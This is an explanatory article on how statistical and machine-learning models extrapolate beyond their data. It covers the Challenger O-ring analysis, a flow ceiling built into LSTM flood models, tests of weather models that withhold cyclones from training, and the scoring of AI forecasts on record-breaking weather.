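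A Gaussian process predicts from nearby data and assumes that the correlation between two outcomes fades as their conditions grow further apart. In a common version, the correlation at distance d is exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale that the modeler chooses or fits. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three. Beyond that, the model returns to its prior, the average and spread that the modeler assumed before seeing the data. Its intervals widen away from the data, unlike those of the Chicago train station model, but only to the width set by the prior.

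Physical models follow equations that may hold in conditions never sampled. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of the gravitational constant, which scientists can measure in a laboratory and then use to calculate the energy a rocket launch requires. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that the equations of atmospheric motion likewise do not change when weather passes a historical record. But most physical models also contain fitted approximations. Weather models need them for clouds too small for the grid, and watershed models need them for their imaginary storage tanks. An approximation tuned to ordinary storms may fail in a record storm even if the equations still hold.

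Some software lets users choose how a model handles conditions outside its data. GBIF, an international network for biodiversity data, describes three settings for models that predict where a species can live. The model can treat all conditions outside the data as unsuitable ("truncate"), carry the value at the edge of the data outward ("clamp"), or extend the trend. According to Buriticá and Engelke, modelers of insurance losses and wildfire risk also often clamp or drop the new cases. Clamping can be a sensible precaution against absurd predictions, but if losses keep rising with temperature, it underestimates them by more as it gets hotter.

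### Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

The cubic formula got the right answer because it had the right shape, and a formula with the wrong shape can fail completely. Pfister and Bühlmann sort the assumptions a modeler can make into three groups: a formula that holds everywhere, a general property such as smoothness or a repeating pattern, and a mechanism such as a physical law. They propose an assumption from the second group, that the relation's slope, or the way its slope changes, is never more extreme outside the data than inside it.

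In the simplest case, suppose that every slope within the data lies between m and M. For any point x₀ in the data and any x above it,

f(x₀) + m(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + M(x − x₀).

Each data point gives its own pair of limits, and the method keeps the tightest. For the cubic, the slopes between −2 and 2 run from 0 to 12, so the limits at x = 4 are 8 and 32. The true value, 64, lies above both because the slope keeps rising and reaches 48 at x = 4. If the modeler bounds the rate at which the slope changes, the limits become 8 and 56, which is still too low. Bounding the third derivative, the rate at which that rate changes, gives exactly 64 for both limits, because a cubic's third derivative is constant. The data show that it is constant only between −2 and 2, so the modeler has to assume that it stays constant out to 4.

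Even when nobody fully trusts the assumption, the gap between the limits can at least be used to flag unfamiliar cases. Pfister and Bühlmann divide the gap by the typical size of the noise to get a score. A score of 0 means that the assumption allows only one answer, and a score above 1 means that extrapolation may add more error than the noise does.

Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, assumes that noise is added to the condition before it affects the outcome, Y = g(X + η), whereas most statistical models add noise to the outcome itself, Y = g(X) + η. Suppose a river gauge can be off by up to 0.3 feet. On some days when it reads 10.0 feet, the water is really at 10.3, and technicians measure the flow at that height. A record that stops at 10.0 therefore contains some information about slightly higher water. To extract it, the model has to fit the whole spread of outcomes at each reading,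 because the average alone combines days when the water was above the reading with days when it was below.

Shen and Meinshausen prove that if noise is added to the input, the noise has no upper limit, and g always rises (or always falls) smoothly, then the spread of outcomes within the data determines the spread everywhere outside it. If the noise is added to the outcome instead, models that match within the data can differ without limit outside it. In a finite sample the noise has a largest value, which limits how far beyond the data engression, their method, can predict. Larger noise extends that distance, which is the opposite of its usual effect. In the air pollution test, engression stayed accurate for some distance past the training range and then began to drift, while the predictions of ordinary networks of the same design scattered as soon as they left the range.

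*ANGLE* (2026), which extends engression to outcomes that are directions, assumes that the functions involved are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly near every point. This assumption looks stronger but helps less. Two analytic functions that agree on any interval agree everywhere, so in theory a function's values on the sampled interval determine it everywhere. But the agreement has to be exact. Adding 0.001 × (x/2)²⁰ to the cubic keeps it analytic and changes it by at most 0.001 between −2 and 2, but by more than 1,000 at x = 4. No realistic amount of noisy data would rule out the extra term, so a modeler needs another reason to leave it out.

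Buriticá and Engelke start from a different idea of where the data end. Most theory treats the support as a fixed range. In environmental data, the largest value on record usually keeps growing as the record lengthens, so they define extrapolation relative to the sample. Their method, called progression, first converts the condition and the outcome to a common scale that reflects how rare each value is. On that scale, they assume, the typical outcome for very large conditions follows a simple formula,

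median of Y* ≈ a x* + b (x*)^β,

where the stars mark converted values, a lies between −1 and 1, and β is at least 0 and less than 1. The method fits this formula to the cases near the edge of the data, extends it and converts the result back. Converting values larger than any on record requires a formula for each variable's own tail, which comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

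They show that the near-linear relation holds for a broad class of models, including many with noise added to the outcome, for which engression has no guarantee. This doesn't contradict Shen and Meinshausen's proof, because progression assumes that conditions have no fixed upper limit and that the relation settles into a regular pattern as they grow. Under these assumptions, progression's relative error is guaranteed to shrink toward zero as the edge of the data moves outward. This is useful when smaller cases lead up to the extreme ones. It would not have helped with the pandemic in the Chicago train data, because the stations did not empty gradually beforehand.

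### The O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger

On the night of January 27, 1986, NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, spent three hours discussing whether to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was 31 °F. Earlier launches had all taken place between 53 and 81 °F, so the forecast was 22 degrees below the coldest of them, while the launChes themselves covered a range of only 28 degrees. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and hot gas had damaged some of them on previous flights. Challenger launched, gas leaked through a joint, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven crew members.

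Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints the introduction to a 1989 study of the decision by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. According to that study, a set of seven flights with O-ring damage played an important part in the discussion. Two rings had suffered damage at 53 °F, two at 75 °F, and one on each of the flights in between, which looks like no trend at all. (The charts that Thiokol faxed to NASA that night were even less informative, according to Stanford University's *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*.) Sixteen flights without damage were missing, because the engineers felt that they added nothing about the effect of temperature. The full record, from the Stanford data, looks quite different:

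| Temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63 °F | 4 | 4 | 5 of 24 |
| 66–70 °F | 10 | 2 | 2 of 60 |
| 72–81 °F | 9 | 1 | 2 of 54 |

All four of the coldest flights had O-ring damage, compared with three of the other nineteen. A plot of only the damaged flights can show how many O-rings are damaged when at least one is, but showing how the chance of any damage changes with temperature also requires the undamaged flights. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* prints the plots with and without the undamaged flights one above the other.

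The usual way to fit a probability to such data is logistic regression, which draws a straight line through the logarithm of the odds. For the 23 flights it gives

ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = 5.085 − 0.1156t,

where p is the chance of damage to each ring and t is the temperature in °F. Each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 percent. At 31 °F the curve gives p = 0.82, as University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* calculates, or about five damaged rings out of six. The standard 95 percent interval for p runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.99, so the curve is compatible with one damaged ring or with all six.

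Small decisions about the data also change the estimate. On the 75 °F flight with two damaged rings, unlike the other damaged flights, gas had blown past the rings without eroding them. Leaving that flight out raises the Stanford analysis's estimate at 31 °F to 0.96. National Academies Press' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* counts only erosion, which has nearly the same effect, and reports 0.95 with a 90 percent interval from 0.5 to 1.0. It attributes the interval's width to the extrapolation.

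These intervals still leave out the largest uncertainty, which is whether the same curve continues below 53 °F. None of the 23 flights launched in colder weather. A curve that follows the fitted one down to 53 °F and then stays flat, as a decision tree's prediction would, fits those flights equally well, but it gives each ring a 26 percent chance of damage at 31 °F instead of 82 percent.

The difference may not have mattered much for the decision that night. If each ring had a 26 percent chance of damage and the rings failed independently, the chance of damage to at least one of the six was 1 − 0.74⁶, or about 84 percent. Apart from independence, this estimate assumes only that more cold doesn't make the rings safer, and the engineers had physical grounds for that. Thiokol acknowledged in its message to NASA that colder rings would be harder and would take longer to seat. *Case study*, a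 chapter of an online statistics course, recounts that Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, first recommended not launching below 53 °F, which amounts to not using the model below the lowest temperature in its data. Lund changed that assessment under pressure.

Each joint had a second ring behind the first, so it could hold even if the first was damaged. The National Academies Press analysis multiplies three probabilities for a single joint: 0.95 for erosion of the first ring, 0.292 for gas then blowing past it, and 0.286 for erosion of the second ring after that. The product is about 0.08. For the joint to fail, the eroded second ring must also fail, which had not happened on any flight before Challenger. The analysis does not settle on a probability for this last step but shows the results for different values. If it were one in four, the 90 percent interval for the probability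 of a failed joint somewhere on the mission would run from 1 to 12 percent.

### Predicting a model's accuracy in new conditions

The O-ring estimates predict an outcome, but developers often want to predict how accurate a model will be in conditions where they haven't tested it. Accuracy depends on the true outcomes, so where the data don't identify the outcomes, they don't identify the accuracy either. Pfister and Bühlmann illustrate this with two artificial datasets, one generated from a straight line and one from a curve. A fitted line has nearly the same typical error on both, 0.31 on the first and 0.30 on the second, but outside the range of the data it predicts well only for the first.

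Performance figures sometimes carry over anyway. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models that had done best on the old images mostly did best on the new ones too. Miller, Taori and colleagues then found a more general pattern, which they reported in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They compared many models on ordinary test images and on images from changed conditions, including satellite photographs from later years and wildlife pictures from new camera locations. In many of these comparisons the models fell close to a straight line,

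Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new conditions) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a model that scores 90 percent on ordinary images would score about 78 percent on the others, and one that scores 95 percent would score about 87.

To draw that line, someone must first test several models in the new conditions. Developers can then use the line to predict how another model will do there, but it gives no values of a and b for conditions that nobody has sampled.

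Accuracy in ordinary conditions does not always predict accuracy in new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues found only a weak relation between the two for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse in the new conditions. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases by comparing too narrow a selection of models. On those datasets, a developer who picked the model with the best ordinary score would be picking one of the worst for the new conditions.

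Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree with each other tends to follow the same line. Measuring agreement requires images from the new conditions but no correct labels, so developers can estimate the line before labeling the images.

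## What happens when extremes are withheld from training?

Researchers can test how well a model extrapolates by removing some recorded conditions from the data used to fit it, then comparing its predictions for those conditions with the true outcomes. They use this test because they cannot measure a model's error in conditions that nobody has recorded. Hydrologists have used such tests for decades, and researchers now apply them to neural networks that forecast floods and weather.

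### Dry years and wet years

Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a hierarchy of tests for watershed models, with harder tests for harder uses. The simplest is the usual check on a held-back period. A model meant for a different climate needs a differential split-sample test, which splits the record by conditions. To predict a wetter future, the modeler sets the parameters on dry years and tests the model on wet ones, and does the reverse for a drier future.

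Suppose a model treats the soil of a hillside as a tank that spills into the river when it is full. If the model is trained only on dry years, when the water in the tank never rises above 80 millimeters, capacities of 100 and 200 millimeters fit the record equally well. Then a storm in a wet year adds 130 millimeters to a tank that already holds 50. The smaller tank spills 80 millimeters into the river, and the larger one spills nothing. Only a test that includes wet years would reveal that the model has the wrong capacity.

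Assigning years to the training and test sets at random doesn't solve the problem, because both sets almost always get some of the extremes. If a record contains 20 great floods, a random half-and-half split has about a one in a million chance of putting all 20 in the test set. The score then measures performance on floods much like those in the training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) makes the same point about StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms. Its developers set a boundary for extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, and excluded all 96 storm windows beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey.

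Klemeš considered complete success in these tests necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to be adequate. A model that passes on the wettest years in the record can still fail in a wetter one.

### Floods withheld from river models

Many hydrologists expected neural networks to predict extreme floods less accurately than models built on physical understanding. *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 498 American river basins. The main model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent neural network that processes a year of weather data one day at a time and carries numbers forward as its memory.

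They estimated how rare each year's largest flood was for its river. They then trained the LSTM only on years whose largest flood was no rarer than a five-year flood, and tested it on years with rarer ones. For comparison, they calibrated the Sacramento model, a conventional watershed model, on the same training years. They also included the US National Water Model, but government staff had already calibrated it on 2009–2013 data without leaving out any floods.

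The code behind the published results mistakenly started each year on January 10 instead of October 1 when separating training years from test years, so some months could land in the wrong set. Frame and colleagues published new results in *Corrigendum to “Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events”* (2023). The LSTM still did better than the Sacramento model on all nine performance measures and at every level of flood rarity. Both models' errors grew at a similar rate as floods became rarer, much as they had when the training data included large floods. For floods rarer than a 25-year flood, the National Water Model was now the most accurate, but it had the advantage of being calibrated on data that included extremes.

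Withholding the floods didn't make the LSTM fail, at least compared with a conventional model. This may be because the experiment removed floods that were large for each river, but not all large flows. The Sacramento model was fitted to each river separately, whereas the LSTM trained on all 498 rivers together. An ordinary flood on a wet river can exceed a rare flood on a dry one when both are measured as a depth of water over the basin. The LSTM's training data may therefore have included flows as large as many of those in the test, although Frame and colleagues did not check this explanation.

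The study also tested an LSTM that must account for all the water entering it. This version was expected to cope better with unprecedented rain, because an ordinary LSTM can drop the excess. In the original results, it predicted the withheld floods less accurately than the ordinary LSTM.

Small changes in the training data can also matter. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) describes a neural network that imitates a standard river simulation program, and tests it on the Mississippi's 2011 flood, which was not in the network's training data. With the most complete training data, the network could extrapolate from one major flood to this larger one. It failed badly when part of that data was set aside for validation, which is standard practice.

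### How a network can have a highest possible flood

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, repeated the withheld-flood test and added a hybrid, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional watershed model. The hybrid was slightly better than the ordinary LSTM at predicting the most extreme floods. The ordinary LSTM's predictions for those floods had no upper tail, as if they were capped.

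In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) studied this limit without withholding any floods. They trained five LSTMs on ten years of records from Swiss river basins. The largest flow in those records was 183 millimeters per day, measured as the depth of water leaving the basin. But the highest flow the trained networks could output, whatever the weather, averaged only 73 millimeters per day.

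The ceiling follows from the network's arithmetic. Each of its 64 memory cells holds a number c, which the network updates every day:

c(today) = f × c(yesterday) + i × g.

Here g is new information, mainly from the day's weather. The input gate, i, sets how much of it enters the cell, and the forget gate, f, sets how much of yesterday's value remains. Whatever the input, the gates lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. One day's rain therefore always adds less than 1 to c, whether 100 millimeters fall or 1,000.

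The network then limits the cell's value again:

h = o × tanh(c),

where the output gate, o, also lies between 0 and 1. The function tanh rises quickly and then flattens. It is 0.76 at c = 1, 0.96 at c = 2 and 0.995 at c = 3, and it never reaches 1. Finally, the network multiplies each cell's h by a fixed weight w, adds the 64 results together and adds a constant b. Since every h lies between −1 and 1, the prediction cannot exceed

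b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₆₄|.

Training sets these weights, and after training the limit is fixed.

In practice, the output stopped rising even sooner. Baste and colleagues chose 201 very wet days in 25 basins and replaced the recorded rain with amounts expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The output never exceeded 60 millimeters per day, even when they tried a meter of rain a day for three or five days, far more than is realistic.

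The model could reach 73 only if every cell were at its limit at the same time. In the one-day storms that Baste and colleagues examined most closely, many cells stayed well below their limits, and heavier rain hardly changed how many came close. Either the input gate kept most of the new rain out of the cells, or the forget gate discarded much of what they already held. Longer storms brought more cells close to their limits because the cells' values could build up over several days.

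The effect was strongest in the three basins with the most runoff. A 300-year storm brought 39 percent more rain than a 50-year storm, but the LSTM predicted only 6 percent more flow, while a hybrid model predicted 51 percent more. Hydrologists usually expect a larger share of rain to run off in heavier storms, as more of the ground becomes saturated.

Larger networks and more varied data raised the ceiling but did not remove the problem. All the figures below are in millimeters per day.

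| Network and training data | Theoretical limit | Highest output in the tests | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cells, Swiss rivers | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss rivers | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss and American rivers | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Including extreme floods in the training data was therefore not enough to make the network reproduce them. Only 66 daily flows in the Swiss training data exceeded 73 millimeters, about 0.01 percent of the total. The design allows training to produce larger weights, but fitting those few days might make the network less accurate on ordinary ones. Baste and colleagues couldn't determine whether this trade-off, noise in the data, or the way training scores errors was the main cause. When they added a penalty for the largest errors, the theoretical limit rose to 101 millimeters, but the highest outputs did not rise with it and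 overall accuracy fell.

On recorded weather, the ordinary LSTM was still more accurate than the hybrid, both overall and on the 201 wet days whose rain Baste and colleagues later replaced with artificial storms. Nobody has measured the flow those storms would cause, so the tests show that the LSTM's response is implausible but not how large its errors are. Baste and colleagues chose artificial storms partly because no modeler would deliberately leave known floods out of a working model. That is a fair objection to treating scores on withheld floods as estimates of everyday performance. Withheld floods are still useful as stand-ins for a future flood larger than any on record, and their true flows are known.

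### Tropical cyclones removed from a weather model

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a more severe test by removing strong cyclones across the whole tropics from the training data of FourCastNet. This neural network predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then repeats the step from its own prediction. Its training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

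Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centers. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample from 1979 to 2015 in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. These samples made up a quarter of the data and included nearly all storms of Category 3 and above. To check whether any effect came from simply having less data, they made another version with a quarter of the samples removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept. In two further versions, they removed strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic.

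They trained five networks on each version and five on the full data, 25 in all. They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5 in ERA5. For each storm and network, they made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions.

| Strong cyclones in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All kept, full dataset | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
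| All kept, a quarter of other samples removed | About the same |
| None | Strengthening slowed near 988 hPa and barely passed 980 |
| None from the basin tested, but others kept | All storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

Networks trained without strong cyclones predicted a Category 3 storm where a Category 5 storm occurred. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the networks predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

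This did not show up in the usual scores. The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weak cyclones. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, because a cyclone's path depends largely on surrounding winds that are not unusual.

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics. Those storms didn't help. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released as water vapor condenses, and the relation between pressure and wind also differs. Checking only whether each pressure value lay within the training range would not have flagged the Category 5 storms.

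Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms tested, networks trained without strong cyclones from that region did as well as networks trained on the full data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs indirectly reveal location, so a network could have tied its predictions to one ocean. They suggest the remaining gap in performance may come from having fewer strong storms to train on. That explanation is more convincing for the western Pacific, which accounted for about 51 percent of the removed cyclones, than for the North Atlantic, with about 9 percent.

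The networks trained without extremes also made forecasts that violated a basic physical balance between pressure and wind near a cyclone's center. But the networks trained on all the data violated it about as badly, so this fault doesn't explain why only the first group failed on strong storms.

Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model on one kind of weather. They expect newer models to have the same limitation because most learn in the same way. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* tests newer models on record-breaking weather that occurred naturally. There is also little evidence outside this experiment that models can apply what they learn in one ocean to another. *3DTCR* (2026) describes a model, trained only on western North Pacific storms, that adds detail to coarse cyclone forecasts. It produced plausible storm cores for Hurricane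 Milton in the Atlantic and Tropical Storm John in the eastern Pacific, but there were no equally detailed reference data to check them against.

### Heavy rain from other regions

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai 60 millimeters of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometers wide. The highest total for that area in the training data of current AI weather models was 33 millimeters. Two of these models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimeters five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) considers two explanations. The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they might have used similar storms from other regions that were at least as strong, which the paper calls translocation.

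Researchers continued GraphCast's training on modified data. Wherever a similar storm outside the Dubai area had brought more than 30 millimeters of rain in 12 hours, they lowered the figure to 30, but they left Dubai's own data unchanged. The new version's rainfall forecast for the 2024 Dubai storm fell to slightly above 30 millimeters, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly and its global scores hardly changed.

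The experiment lowered the recorded rain but didn't remove the storms, so the modified data paired the conditions for very heavy rain with false, lower amounts. GraphCast applies many of the same parameters everywhere, so this error could spread to Dubai. The experiment shows that forecasts for Dubai depend on rain recorded elsewhere, but not what GraphCast would have predicted if the heavy storms had been missing. The cyclone experiment is better evidence on that question.

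As with the Swiss rivers, training on stronger cases did not guarantee a good forecast. GraphCast's training data included a comparable storm with 126 millimeters of rain in 12 hours. Yet for the five heaviest such storms in the test years, each with at least 90 millimeters, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimeters. This may be partly because GraphCast tends to smooth out small, intense features, which also affects its forecasts of common weather.

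In *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?*, Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) set out a more direct test for rain. They train one network on a detailed climate simulation of western Europe and another on the same simulation with the heaviest rainfall masked. They then compare how much rain each network gives for events of a chosen rarity, such as a 100-year storm, with the amount in the full simulation. Because the full simulation still contains the masked extremes, they can check whether the second network produces them at the right frequency as well as the right size. Their conference abstract does not report results.

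In the experiments so far, a lack of local examples has hurt forecasts less than a lack of similar events anywhere in the training data. For FourCastNet, Atlantic cyclones partly made up for missing Pacific ones, but weaker cyclones and equally deep storms driven by different physical processes did not. A developer checking for unsampled regimes therefore needs to check whether the same physical process has occurred at the same strength anywhere in the data. Dubai's storm, for example, was outside the local record but well within the range of similar storms across the Northern Hemisphere.

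If strong cases exist elsewhere, developers can add them to the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained partly on a worldwide database of past cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts had an average lead-time advantage of a day or more over leading operational models. If no comparable case exists anywhere, reweighting can't help, as with the loan record that had no recession. Sun and colleagues suggest generating stronger cyclones with physical models and training on those too. Developers would still have to place each artificial cyclone in realistic global weather without causing unphysical forecasts.

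## Do AI weather models fail on record-breaking weather?

Record-breaking weather goes beyond a model's training data, so researchers can use it to test the model on extremes without withholding storms from training. In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published the first global test of AI models on such records, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, and concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Between June and October, three other groups published analyses arguing that much of the apparent failure came from how the test scored the forecasts, a problem that can affect any model tested on rare events.

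### The records of 2020

Several earlier studies, including *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024), had found AI models competitive on extremes. But many of these studies counted the top 5 percent of values as extreme. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter standard, testing the models on record-breaking values. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 in ERA5, the dataset on which most AI weather models train. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record.

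By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break the record in thousands of neighboring cells, twice a day for as long as it lasts, so these are not all separate events. With two readings a day, the grid produces about 179 million temperatures a year, and fewer than one in a thousand of them were heat records, so record-breaking weather would have little effect on a pooled score.

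The test compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time instead of an ensemble. The test measured accuracy by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error.

Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind more accurately. But HRES was the most accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days. The ranking was the same for the 2018 records.

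The AI models also predicted too few records. Their forecasts were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold, and these errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record. Zhang and colleagues compared this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, much like the ceiling on the flood networks' output. HRES showed a much weaker form of this tendency.

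### Why a perfect forecast can look too cautious

A forecast's shortfall can grow with the size of the record even if nothing caps the model's predictions. Suppose tomorrow's temperature, measured as a departure from normal, is the sum of a signal that forecasters can see today and noise that nobody can predict. The signal and the noise are independent, have the same distribution and average zero. The best forecast of the average outcome is then the signal alone.

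Now take only the days on which the outcome was 3. Signal and noise have the same distribution, so neither is likely to have contributed more than the other, and on average each contributed 1.5. The forecast on those days was therefore 1.5 too low on average. On days when the outcome was 4, it was 2 too low. In general,

average shortfall when the outcome is y = y − y/2 = y/2.

In this example, the signal has no upper limit and the forecaster has made no mistake. But anyone who picks the days with extreme outcomes also picks days when the noise happened to be large.

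Worse forecasts can get better scores on those days. Suppose the signal and the noise each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average squared error of three forecasts: the signal, the signal doubled, and the signal plus a new random draw of noise.

| Days scored | Signal | Signal doubled | Signal plus fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Days when the outcome was 3 | 2.75 | 2 | 3.75 |
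| Days when the outcome was 4 | 4.5 | 2 | 5.5 |

Doubling the signal doubles the squared error over all days, but it looks like the best method on the extreme days alone. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma: if people judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened, forecasters score best by exaggerating.

Zhang and colleagues discussed this problem and, to avoid it, ran another test using only cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record. In the example, outcomes average 3 on days when the forecast is 3, so selecting by forecast creates no shortfall. HRES still did better, though the test had far fewer cases and left out every record that either model failed to predict. They also compared how many real records each model predicted with how many of its predicted records came true. HRES also did better than GraphCast on this measure,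 which counts both misses and false alarms.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, raise the related objection that the comparison with HRES was not like-for-like because it involved different types of forecast. Training an AI model to minimize squared error teaches it to predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES computes one possible course of the weather, which is closer to the last column of the table.

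This explains the shortage of predicted records better than the size of the errors. In the example, the real outcome and the signal plus fresh noise each pass 3 on about 1.7 percent of days, while the signal alone does so on only 0.13 percent. A perfect forecast of the average would therefore predict far too few records. But fresh noise is unrelated to the noise that actually occurs, so on days when the outcome is 3, the forecast in the last column is also 1.5 too low on average, and its squared error is the largest of the three. So being a single simulation can't by itself explain why HRES had smaller errors on records.

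Wessel and colleagues found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80 percent of heat records, whereas a random draw from the ensemble would do so about half the time. HRES may have better information about the state of the atmosphere, or it may run warm compared with the ensemble. The data used to represent the true weather may also have contributed to its advantage.

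### Two versions of the truth

Thermometers don't cover the whole globe, so researchers usually check forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather. Two such reconstructions are ERA5 and the HRES analysis, which is ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the moment an HRES forecast starts. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and scored HRES against its own analysis. This common practice is meant to avoid penalizing a model for small differences between the datasets.

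ERA5 and the HRES analysis disagree on many records. On a coarser grid, Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 7,754 heat records for 2020 in ERA5 and 4,102 in the HRES analysis, using the same historical limits for both. Only 2,548 appeared in both. For the records found in ERA5, they then measured every model's two-day forecasts against each dataset. The errors below are in °C for heat and meters per second for wind.

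| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| Fuxi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

On heat records, HRES is the worst of the four models against ERA5 and the best against its own analysis. Cold records show the same reversal, and so do ordinary temperatures, so it has little to do with extremes. Zhang and colleagues had made one comparison on a common dataset, and HRES won it, but that dataset was the HRES analysis. (In fairness to them, the version of GraphCast they used there had also trained on HRES analyses.)

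HRES has the smallest error on wind records, whichever dataset is used as the truth. This is the best-supported part of the original finding, but like the rest, it depends on selecting cases by outcome. When Van Velthoven and colleagues considered only the wind records that both GraphCast and HRES had predicted, GraphCast was more accurate against ERA5, and the two were almost equally accurate against the HRES analysis.

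The models again predicted too few records, and for some models the shortage grew with lead time. ERA5 contained 2,676 wind records on the coarser grid. Fuxi predicted 1,096 wind records two days ahead, not necessarily the same ones, but only 38 ten days ahead. The number of cold records it predicted fell from 694 to 19. This decline is a serious fault for storm warnings, though it is expected of a model that predicts averages, because there are more possible outcomes to average at longer lead times.

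### Scores that count every case

A fair score for rare events has to penalize false alarms as well as misses, so it must include the days on which nothing happened. The simplest such score is for yes-or-no events. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the Brier score is

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 otherwise. If the true chance is q, the average score is

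q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can change only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. Honest forecasts therefore get the best average score, and statisticians call such a score proper. If the score counted only the days when the event happened, it would be (1 − p)², and forecasting 100 percent every day would give the best score.

For a quantity such as temperature, a forecaster can state a whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier score at every possible threshold z and adds up the results:

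CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value at or below z, x is the value that occurs, and 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 if x is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The score has the same units as the forecast. For a forecast of a single value, it equals the absolute difference between that value and x.

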